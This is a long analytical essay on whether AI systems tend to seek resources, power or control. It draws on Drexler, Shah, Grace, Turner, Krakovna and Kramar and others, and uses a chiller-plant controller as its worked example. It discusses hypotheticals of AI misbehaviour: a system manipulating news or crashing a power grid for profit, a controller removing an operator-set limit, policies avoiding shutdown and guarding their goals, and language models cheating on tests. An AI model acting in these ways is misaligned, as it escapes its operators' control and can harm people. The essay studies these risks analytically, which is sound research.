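Drexler argues that a collection of services need not amount to one large agent. Services can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and a client can consult one of them about another. But he warns that people could combine services into a fully general agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge from a combination unintentionally. He sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. One example, which he calls "unpleasantly realistic", is an RL-driven system that has full access to the internet, including other AI services, and aims to maximise the flow of money into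 certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

A milder case could arise in a building where one program runs the chillers, another orders repairs when efficiency drops, and a third buys equipment when repairs become too expensive. If rising energy use sets off repairs and then purchases, the three together acquire resources for cooling, although each has a bounded task and none has that aim. The combined system would not be much of an agent, because programs with fixed triggers could not get a new chiller if the usual supplier closed. It would be more like one if the purchasing program could look for other ways to get a chiller.

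In *Book Review*, a discussion of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander (2019) doubts that services can replace agents in every kind of work. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from, and people manage them with common sense drawn from many other areas. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge can still provide a bounded service. Alexander wonders whether such a system might be easier to train through practice in a simulated world, as evolution in effect trained people, and whether it would then acquire drives along with its abilities.

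Alexander also points out that natural intelligence chooses what to look at, what to read and whom to ask, and that machines may eventually need to do the same. BCOOLER already does a little of this when it tries settings whose effects are uncertain. It explores only permitted settings, so seeking information does not in itself require a goal outside the task. A system that could choose its own reading or question the staff would be harder to constrain. Alexander expects eventual pressure to build agents because they would be more effective, but Drexler disputes this.

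Drexler revisited his report in 2023 in light of large language models. He thought its general picture of AI as services had held up well. But he had expected specialised systems, and a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that one system with such broad abilities would be too complicated to be attractive. It also weakens the comparison with race cars, because when adapting a general model to a narrow job is cheaper than building a narrow one, developers have no economic reason to remove the abilities the job does not need.

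Language models are also a problem for the second premise, that instrumental goals would be useless for a bounded task. Drexler described them as lacking goals but able to play the part of an AI system that plans world conquest, if a prompt leads them to. A system that imitates agents might pursue instrumental goals whether or not they were useful, an implication Drexler called "far from reassuring". He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a set of task-focused ones, but he thought people would probably build such agents anyway. These concerns matter little for BCOOLER, whose networks learned only from records of chiller plants, but they would matter for a controller built around a language model.

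### Does coherence imply goals?

One argument that highly capable systems will have goals comes from the theory of rational choice. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink he prefers. A trader could keep selling him swaps until he had no pennies left. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that anyone who wants to avoid strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative should act as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each possible outcome. Some people inferred that a superintelligent machine, which would surely avoid such losses, must be a utility maximiser and would therefore pursue some goal relentlessly.

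Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, denies that this follows. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out his reasoning in steps:

1. For any behaviour at all, there is a utility function that rates that behaviour higher than every alternative.
2. Coherence arguments therefore do not exclude any behaviour.
3. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
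4. So a system can be coherent without being goal-directed.

The first step needs only a simple construction. Take a thermostat with a setpoint of 68°F and a margin of 1°F. Let $o_1,\dots,o_k$ be its temperature readings so far, $a_k$ its latest command to the furnace, and $f$ the rule that turns the readings into a command. Now define

$$
U_f=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_k=f(o_1,\dots,o_k)\text{ at every step so far}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
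$$

The thermostat scores 1 whatever the weather does, and no score can be higher, so it maximises expected utility perfectly. A broken thermostat does equally well if $f$ is replaced by the rule "always on":

| Reading (°F) | Working thermostat | Thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | on | on |
| 68 | on | on |
| 70 | off | on |
| 68 | off | on |

Each device has a utility of 1 under its own function, even though only one of them controls the temperature. Neither could raise its score by acquiring fuel or staying in service longer, because the score depends only on whether the commands so far matched the rule.

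The working thermostat would not maximise a utility function about temperature, such as one that subtracts points for every degree away from 68, because a better controller would use the weather forecast and start the furnace early. A much more capable maximiser of that function might have reasons to insulate the house or secure its fuel supply. So the question is whether a system's utility function is about outcomes in the world, and coherence alone does not settle this. Drexler makes the related point that a system cannot violate the conditions for rational choice if it never acts, acts only once, or is indifferent between all outcomes.

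*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot whose program finds anything that looks blue and shoots it with a laser. People might call the robot a blue-minimiser and then wonder why it pursues its goal so badly. According to the essay, their mistake was to call it that, because the robot only does what its program specifies.

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it overlooks the role of simplicity. A short program can predict the thermostat by applying its rule. A program that modelled the house, simulated the effects of every possible command and scored them with $U_f$ would be much longer and no more accurate, so the utility function adds nothing to the prediction. A chess program's moves, however, are usually easier to predict by asking what would help it win than by working through its code. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts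 its behaviour does so by modelling it as maximising expected utility. The answer depends slightly on the programming language, since changing the language can change the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed amount.

Shah replied that this kind of test counts too many systems as goal-directed. People who know little about computers often find it easiest to treat a laptop as if it had goals, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to a test based on what is easiest for a particular observer, but it has less force against one based on the shortest program. However, finding that program requires detailed knowledge of how the system behaves, and anyone with that knowledge could check for dangerous behaviour directly.

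BCOOLER is probably a maximiser by Fernandez's standard, because a program that predicted its choices would more or less have to repeat its search. He also expects most maximisers to seek survival and computing power, because a person with the same goal in the same circumstances would. But a person who cared only about the next 15 minutes of energy use and could change only twelve plant settings would have no use for either. Meeting the standard therefore does not imply that BCOOLER would behave like the paperclip maximiser.

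Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, raises a different objection, that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She adds that it applies to the preferences a system actually has, regardless of what preferences an observer could invent to excuse its actions. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than the first membership offered. If the program actually contains a preference for keeping money, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, even though an observer could say that it likes agreeing to things.

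Grace thinks that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort, and correcting the conflict lets it push harder in one direction. The agent is much less likely to end up with a utility function like $U_f$, which would fit whatever it was already doing. She is cautious about how strong this force is, because evolution and culture have not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. If a system has nothing like preferences, the arguments may not apply to it directly, although conflicts with its makers' preferences could have a similar effect.

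Something like this happened when engineers relaxed BCOOLER's contradictory limits. The correction made the controller more consistent and probably more effective, but it still dealt only with the plant. Grace's force may therefore make a system better at pursuing an aim it already has without giving it broader aims.

Shah and Richard Ngo both replied in the comments on Grace's essay. Shah agreed that her argument makes sense for a system that already has weak goals, which coherence may strengthen, but he disputed the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He found it plausible, for example, that a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything. Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system, as opposed to a mathematical one, to maximise expected utility. Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the system, but in a footnote she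 tentatively identifies them by the outcomes that the system's actions tend to favour, which brings back the difficulty of reading preferences from behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a video game. A game character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor designing an artificial liver would learn very little from those theorems. The comparison may be too harsh, since a crude measure of health could still help a hospital decide whom to treat first, but it does show why a utility function would be a poor guide to what is inside a controller.

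Training gives a better reason to expect goals than coherence does. An RL algorithm that scores later outcomes will penalise a policy for going round in circles, even though some utility function would rate circling as ideal. It therefore favours policies that bring about particular outcomes. This is consistent with Shah's objection to arguments from rationality alone, because it adds a premise about how the system came to exist. The training objective also limits this premise. BCOOLER's objective covers only 15 minutes, so training creates no direct pressure to influence what happens afterwards.

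### What reward does to a policy

Even if training favours high reward, the finished policy may not pursue reward. The mechanics of a policy gradient, a common family of RL methods, help to explain why. After the policy takes action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, the simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$
\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)
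$$

where $G_t$ is the return and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes $A_t$ more likely in $S_t$, so a high return makes the policy more likely to do the same thing in similar states. The return determines the size of the change to the weights and then has no further role. The finished policy takes in states and puts out actions, and it never receives the reward unless someone includes it among the inputs.

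Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people should think of reward as something that shapes a network, and not as a description of what the network will value. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Reward changes a policy by making certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network led to those actions.
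3. Early in training, that is unlikely to include any thought of reward.
4. So the trained policy will probably not have reward as its main goal.

Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver the reward. Training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot then discovers what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the reward itself.

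One reply is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is always the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

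This argument offers limited reassurance, because a policy that does not pursue reward may still pursue something else. Turner expects an intelligent version of the robot to steer towards a future with the rubbish put away, across a broad range of situations, and to avoid pressing the button because that might change its values. Preserving one's current goals is one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, so Turner's argument that the robot would not pursue reward relies on it having this other goal.

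Turner has also urged researchers to call the product of RL training a policy instead of an agent. The field adopted "agent" before the era of deep learning, so the word is not evidence about what happens inside a modern network. He would call a policy agentic if it turned out to plan towards a goal represented inside it, and he leans towards thinking RL can produce such policies from pretrained models. Drexler similarly separates the training system from the policy it produces. He notes that when DeepMind trained policies on several Atari games at once, the researchers had to keep adjusting the scores to make them work as learning signals, and could not simply add them up as if they measured value.

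Since then, language models have often cheated on tests, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. People call this "reward hacking", and some took it as evidence against Turner. He replied that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way of completing its task that earns a high score. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner says nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about. He cites an experiment by Anthropic in which its model Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function when it had the chance.

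He has nevertheless become less confident that reward optimisation is unlikely. Language models are trained on text about reward before RL begins, so RL may have reward-related reasoning to strengthen, contrary to the third step of the argument. He also concedes that different motives can produce the same behaviour and that there is not yet a reliable test for the motive. A controller that games its specification by keeping a faulty sensor's reading within its limit could damage a plant's equipment whether or not it values the reward.

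In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without giving it a model to predict the consequences of its actions. Critics have pointed out an exception even there, because these methods can produce a policy that follows the reward when it moves. Suppose only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose the left lever, and it keeps doing so if training stops and the levers are swapped. But if the same method trains a network with a memory, which receives a record of past rewards and sees the levers swap many times during training, that network will still switch levers after a few failures once training has stopped and its weights no longer change.

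Run-time search is a more direct exception to Turner's argument. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, chooses moves largely by their predicted chance of leading to a win, and its training rewarded winning. BCOOLER is a similar exception, because its search looks for low predicted energy use, which is also what its reward measures.

BCOOLER might even count as what Turner calls a "reward optimizer", a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. If one chiller's power meter read too low, the networks would learn to associate that chiller with low energy use, and the program would favour it even if the plant then consumed more electricity. The network that Zhan and colleagues trained is closer to the sort of policy Turner had in mind, since it does not search. But its training relied on a model of heat flow, so Turner's argument does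 not apply straightforwardly to it either.

The case for BCOOLER therefore has to rest, as in Drexler's argument, on the bounds of its task, which are its short list of outputs and its 15-minute window. The engineers chose both limits. If they kept the same selection rule but let BCOOLER count a year of energy use and order new equipment, neither Shah's argument nor Turner's would give much reason to expect it not to acquire resources.

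## Mathematical results on when an optimiser seeks resources or control

How far ahead an objective must look before it pays to seek more control is partly a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a cooling controller that acts every five minutes and has to keep within a limit that its operators chose. All the numbers in this example are invented. The controller could spend 100 kWh once to remove the limit, and would then save 2 kWh at every later step. If its objective covers $T$ steps, including the one in which it pays, the net gain in kWh is

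$$
2(T-1)-100
$$

If the objective never ends but discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$, the savings add up to

$$
2\gamma+2\gamma^2+2\gamma^3+\cdots=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}
$$

| What the objective counts | Later savings (kWh) | Savings minus the cost (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (3 steps) | 4 | −96 |
| One hour (12 steps) | 22 | −78 |
| One week (2,016 steps) | 4,030 | +3,930 |
| Endless, $\gamma=0.95$ | 38 | −62 |
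| Endless, $\gamma=0.99$ | 198 | +98 |

Removing the limit breaks even at 51 steps (a little over four hours), or at a discount factor of about 0.98. An endless objective can still put little weight on the future. At $\gamma=0.95$, for example, the savings continue forever, but those more than a few hours away count for very little.

Even with a long horizon, the controller could remove the limit only if it had an output that did so. None of BCOOLER's twelve outputs would, so it could not remove the limit to save energy even if it counted a week of energy use. Luo and colleagues add that the building-management system checks each action and can change it before passing it to the equipment.

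The controller's world model must also predict that the action will lead to the later savings. If the plant's records included no case of someone lifting the limit, BCOOLER's networks would have no examples of what happens afterwards.

Finally, training must have produced a policy that uses the prediction. A controller that searches does this by design. A network that just executes stored responses would remove the limit only if training had strengthened that response. For that to happen, the network would probably need to have tried something similar during training and received credit for savings that came hours later.

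A short horizon prevents long-term investments but still allows immediate gains. Suppose that one combination of settings made the energy meter read 30 kWh too low in the same step. A controller that minimised the reading would gain 30 kWh at once, even with $\gamma=0$. A small investment can also be recovered quickly. If removing the limit used 3 kWh instead of 100, the 4 kWh saved over the next two steps would exceed the energy used, so a 15-minute window would be long enough. The effects can also last longer than the horizon. The meter might stay wrong for years, even though the controller's objective counted only the first few minutes.

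### The power-seeking theorem

The controller in this example has one objective, whereas Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about a wide range of objectives. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner later argued that trained policies need not pursue reward.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a very small environment:

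```
start ──┬── OFF  (stays there for ever)
        └── ON ──┬── A  (stays there for ever)
                 └── B  (stays there for ever)
```

From the start, the system can shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can then settle in A or in B. Each state pays a fixed reward for every step that the system spends there. Suppose that OFF, A and B pay 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and that only the long-run average matters. There are six possible orders:

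| OFF | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on, go to A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on, go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on, go to B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on, go to B |

Staying on is best in four of the six orders because it allows two outcomes, A and B, not because either is more attractive than OFF. For each order in which OFF has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's gives an order in which A is best, and swapping it with B's gives another in which B is best.

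Turner and colleagues prove that in any finite environment, a system that maximises its long-run average reward will, for most ways of assigning rewards, not end up in any one particular state that repeats for ever, provided that it could reach at least two others. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as such a state, so most assignments favour avoiding it. The paper's example is Pac-Man. If the player dies, the game stays on its final screen, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

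A second result covers every discount factor. Suppose that the possible futures after action $a$ include a copy of the possible futures after action $a'$, with some pairs of states swapped, and that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. Then, for any reward function $R$,

$$
\#\{R' : a \text{ is optimal and } a' \text{ is not}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R' : a' \text{ is optimal and } a \text{ is not}\}
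$$

where $R'$ runs over all the ways of rearranging the rewards in $R$ among the states, and $\#$ means "the number of". The action that keeps more options open wins or ties this count.

The discount factor can still affect how large the advantage is. In the diagram, let each state's reward be a separate random number, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The probability that staying on is optimal then works out at

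$$
\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{6}
$$

At $\gamma=0$, the system compares only the rewards of OFF and ON, so the chance that staying on is optimal is one in two. This chance rises to two in three as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues observe the same effect in their own example, where two actions tie at $\gamma=0$ although one leads to more options. A myopic objective can thus remove the bias towards keeping options open, but it does not create a bias towards shutting down.

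"Power" has a technical meaning in this work. The power of a state $s$ is the value that an optimal policy could obtain from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

$$
\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]
$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the system can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With random rewards between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and ON has 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The definition does not refer to other people or to control over them.

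The action most likely to be optimal is not always the one that leads to more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with two actions. One leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This is possible because power is an average, so large gains under a few reward functions can raise it, whereas an action can be optimal for most reward functions by being only slightly better under each.

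The theorem assumes an optimal policy in a finite, fully observable environment. "Most" means a majority when every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, which makes some arrangements more likely than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

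### Extending the result to trained policies

A trained controller is unlikely to be optimal, so the theorem does not apply directly to BCOOLER. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as which outcomes carry the reward, can redirect its choices. They found that many procedures meet this condition, including some that learn from experience, and that it is enough to produce a similar tendency to seek power.

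Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied this result to what a system might learn in training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which a policy earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the policy ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit the training data the training-compatible set, and argue roughly as follows:

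1. Training constrains a goal only in the situations that occurred during training.
2. Suppose that the system later reaches a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states that it never saw in training.
3. Take any training-compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the system could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training data equally well, but it makes staying on the best choice.
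4. If there are $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour staying on. Staying on is therefore best for at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals.

With two such states, the fraction is two thirds, as in the diagram. With a thousand it is 99.9 per cent.

The third step depends on the horizon. In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, so the swap works if the system's visits to the other state, after discounting, add up to more than one. If a controller with five-minute steps needed an hour to reach that state and could then stay there, the discount factor $\gamma$ would have to be above about 0.85. As $\gamma$ rises, more states qualify and the fraction grows.

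Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the system learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, and that the new situation cannot lead to any state that occurred in training. They also assume finitely many states and actions, a high discount factor, and no negative rewards.

The last assumption matters for a cooling plant because BCOOLER's reward is the negative of energy use, so it is never above zero. If reward stopped accumulating at shutdown, the controller would receive no further penalty, and shutting down would be its best option. If the rule-based program took over and its energy use still counted, staying on would probably score better. So even with a long horizon, whether an energy-saving controller had a reason to avoid shutdown would depend on how its objective treated the period afterwards.

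*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises this line of work by saying that power-seeking is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". But it leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and cites Turner's later argument about reward as a reason for caution. That caution applies especially to the assumption that the system has learned a goal, because a service-style policy may not have learned one.

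### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If the reward is 3 for OFF, 1 for A and 2 for B, an optimal policy shuts down, even though four of the six ways to assign those rewards would have favoured staying on. That count matters only if the system could easily have ended up with one of the other assignments. The objection applies well to BCOOLER's selection rule, because engineers wrote down what it minimises.

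Krakovna and Kramar have a partial answer, since training may not determine what a learned goal favours in new situations. Their fraction then depends on drawing a goal at random from those compatible with training. Real training methods presumably favour some goals over others, perhaps simpler ones, and it is hard to say whether that would make shutdown more or less attractive. Thorstad also argues that training systems on a wider range of situations leaves less room for their goals to go wrong.

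The count also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the system can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the diagram, splitting OFF into three states, which might differ only in the message on a screen, would make shutdown best for three fifths of the arrangements. If a sensible system would treat the three as equivalent, then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original argument against shutdown relied on that number.

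Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asks what the agent would probably choose. For any two acts, it is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' result. In the diagram, OFF ranks above A in half the orders and above B in half, but above both in only a third.

Gallow finds some bias towards choices that lead to further choices. In one example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Most of the plans begin with waiting, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to prefer acts that leave less to chance.

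But a bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose the agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette may lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stay safe. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement.

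The results differ partly because the agents can care about different things. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so an agent cannot prefer one route to a state over another unless the description of the state includes the route. Gallow allows preferences about the act itself. For example, a machine that wanted to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize the world's computers, even if they would speed up the calculation later.

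Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to make that much, because trying would take a lot of time and might fail. The same distinction applies to the cooling controller when its objective covers one hour. It would use less energy without the limit, but removing the limit would use more energy than it saved in that hour.

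Even where the theorems apply, showing that an agent would avoid being switched off falls far short of showing that it would take over. Thorstad points out that most people pursue money but hardly any rob banks, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that an agent wants power enough to accept almost any harm to others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the claim that power is useful for many goals contains some truth but may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. For instance, one option might give a controller an extra chiller and another a wider temperature range. Neither includes everything that the other makes possible, so it is unclear which gives more power.

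These objections weaken the inference from "most goals" to what any particular machine will do. They don't affect the arithmetic about the operator's limit, which doesn't assume random goals. If removing the limit would raise an optimiser's score on its known objective over a week, and the optimiser can predict this and act on it, it doesn't matter how many other possible goals would lead to the same result.

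### When competence requires a world model

In the earlier arithmetic, the controller also had to predict what removing the limit would do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines when a competent policy must contain such knowledge. Its theorem covers policies that receive a goal as an input and can pursue many different goals. A goal may be a sequence, such as "start the pump, then open the valve", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the policy's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

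If the policy meets this standard for some depth greater than one, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct approximately how the environment works. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that someone could extract from the policy. Then

$$
|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

If an event has a probability of one half, a policy that is optimal for goals of depth 51 would reveal that probability to within 0.1. A policy half as successful as an optimal one would give the same guarantee with goals of depth 101. Even a policy that often fails must therefore contain accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough sequences.

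The proof extracts this information by giving the policy a series of either-or goals and observing which alternative it tries to achieve. Suppose a pump starts on some fraction of attempts. An experimenter could offer the policy two goals, one achieved if the pump starts at most three times in ten and the other if it starts more often. A competent policy will pursue the more likely one. By repeating the choice with different thresholds, the experimenter can narrow down the probability without looking inside the network.

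Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained policies failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, and the average error fell as the policies learned to handle deeper goals.

Their second theorem is about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. Even if an agent's policy is optimal for every such goal, no procedure can usefully bound the environment's transition probabilities from the policy's choices. A myopic agent can therefore perform its task perfectly without having learned how its environment works. This fits Drexler's view that a bounded service can do without much of the knowledge that a general planner needs.

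A myopic system can have a world model without contradicting the theorem. BCOOLER looks only 15 minutes ahead, but it has a world model because engineers built one in. A system can also have a world model without being goal-directed, as a weather program does. Richens and colleagues stress that their result proves that a policy contains the information in a world model, not that it uses this information to plan.

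The result is relevant to resource-seeking because it links the range of tasks a policy can perform to the information it must contain. A policy that could carry out many multi-step tasks involving permissions, purchases and equipment would need to contain a good deal of information about how they work, which might include the information needed to remove a limit. A policy that has only ever adjusted water temperatures need not contain that information.

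Richens and colleagues assume that the policy observes its environment fully, that the environment's rules stay the same over time, and that every state can always be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to policies that observe only part of their environment. This matters in practice because nobody can measure everything that affects a chiller plant.

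### Which assumptions a plant controller fails

BCOOLER fails several of the conditions that these arguments need:

| Condition | Argument that needs it | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon is long enough to repay the cost | The limit-removal calculation | Counts 15 minutes of energy use |
| The controller can choose whether to shut down | Turner and colleagues on shutdown; Krakovna and Kramar | No candidate setting controls its own shutdown |
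| The policy is optimal | Turner and colleagues | Searches with imperfect predictions |
| The policy learned a goal in training | Krakovna and Kramar | Engineers wrote the selection rule, and nobody has shown that the networks contain a goal |
| The policy can pursue many goals on request | Richens and colleagues | Has one fixed objective |
| The rules of the environment stay the same | Richens and colleagues | Chillers get dirty and sensors drift |

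These failures support the claim that such a controller need not seek resources or control. One example is enough to establish this, since a controller with a three-step horizon can minimise its objective perfectly without using 100 kWh to remove a limit.

Each theorem gives conditions under which some tendency to seek resources or control follows. If a controller doesn't meet those conditions, there is one less reason to expect the tendency. This doesn't show that the controller cannot seek control, because something else could still produce the same behaviour. For example, a network that learned by imitating operators who always lifted a limit on hot days, and that had an output for doing so, would lift the limit too, even if it had no horizon, world model or goal of its own.

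The strongest argument that a controller cannot remove a limit, whatever it has learned, is that none of its actions can affect that limit. But whether this is true depends on everything its outputs might lead to, including what people do in response. BCOOLER had no output for changing its constraints, for example, but engineers relaxed some of them. A controller with a long horizon and a good model of its engineers could, in principle, have behaved in ways that made this more likely. BCOOLER's search would not have favoured such behaviour, because it looked only 15 minutes ahead and any saving would have come much later. The mathematics does not determine whether daily retraining could still favour it, because that depends on what the networks learn.

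## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

The arguments so far do not settle whether BCOOLER's networks contain a goal. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several formal tests for agency or goal-directedness. Their papers discuss thermostats, mice in mazes and language models but not chiller plants, so any conclusion about BCOOLER is an inference from their definitions.

### Agents and devices

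Several of the tests build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can use the laws of physics to predict where a stone will fall, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. A chess player's moves are easier to predict by assuming that she wants to win and working out what a rational person would do in her position. This is the intentional stance, and people can take it towards animals and machines too. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

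Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A "device" description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An "agent" description names something that the system maximises and derives the outputs from that, allowing for occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to a record of behaviour, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

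$$
P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}
$$

In the most general version, a description $\ell$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell}$ in the average, so each extra bit halves that weight.

The experiments used an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the object's next move could depend only on the square in front of it and its last move, while in each agent description the object aimed for one balloon. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

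On another path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agent descriptions that allowed for a change of goal predicted this path much better than the device descriptions did, but agent descriptions with a fixed goal predicted it much worse. Whether the object counted as an agent therefore depended on which goals the observer had included.

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent. "Start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the setpoint" are about equally short descriptions, so a difference of a few bits could determine the classification. A thermostat with a margin is probably a device, because inside the margin the furnace can be on or off at the same temperature. The relay rule explains this, but a simple goal of 68°F does not.

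An agent description of BCOOLER can be shorter than the shortest device description by only a limited number of bits, the number needed to write down a search. This is because a device description can be any program, including BCOOLER's own, which already contains the search. BCOOLER looks more like an agent when the device description is a table of its settings for every combination of 50 sensor readings. That table would be impossibly long, whereas "choose the permitted settings with the lowest predicted energy use" is short, even after adding the networks that make the predictions.

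Orseau and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This would penalise a device program that had to evaluate 100,000 candidates, but not the planning in the agent description. They warn that everything might then look like an agent, and propose offsetting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. BCOOLER is therefore probably an agent on this test, but the margin depends on how the observer sets the penalties.

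A system can count as an agent here without searching at run time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that plays well even when it proposes moves without looking ahead. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

### Changing what the actions do

One objection to this method is that it considers only what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

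Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips and ends up on the wrong side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$
0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70
$$

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

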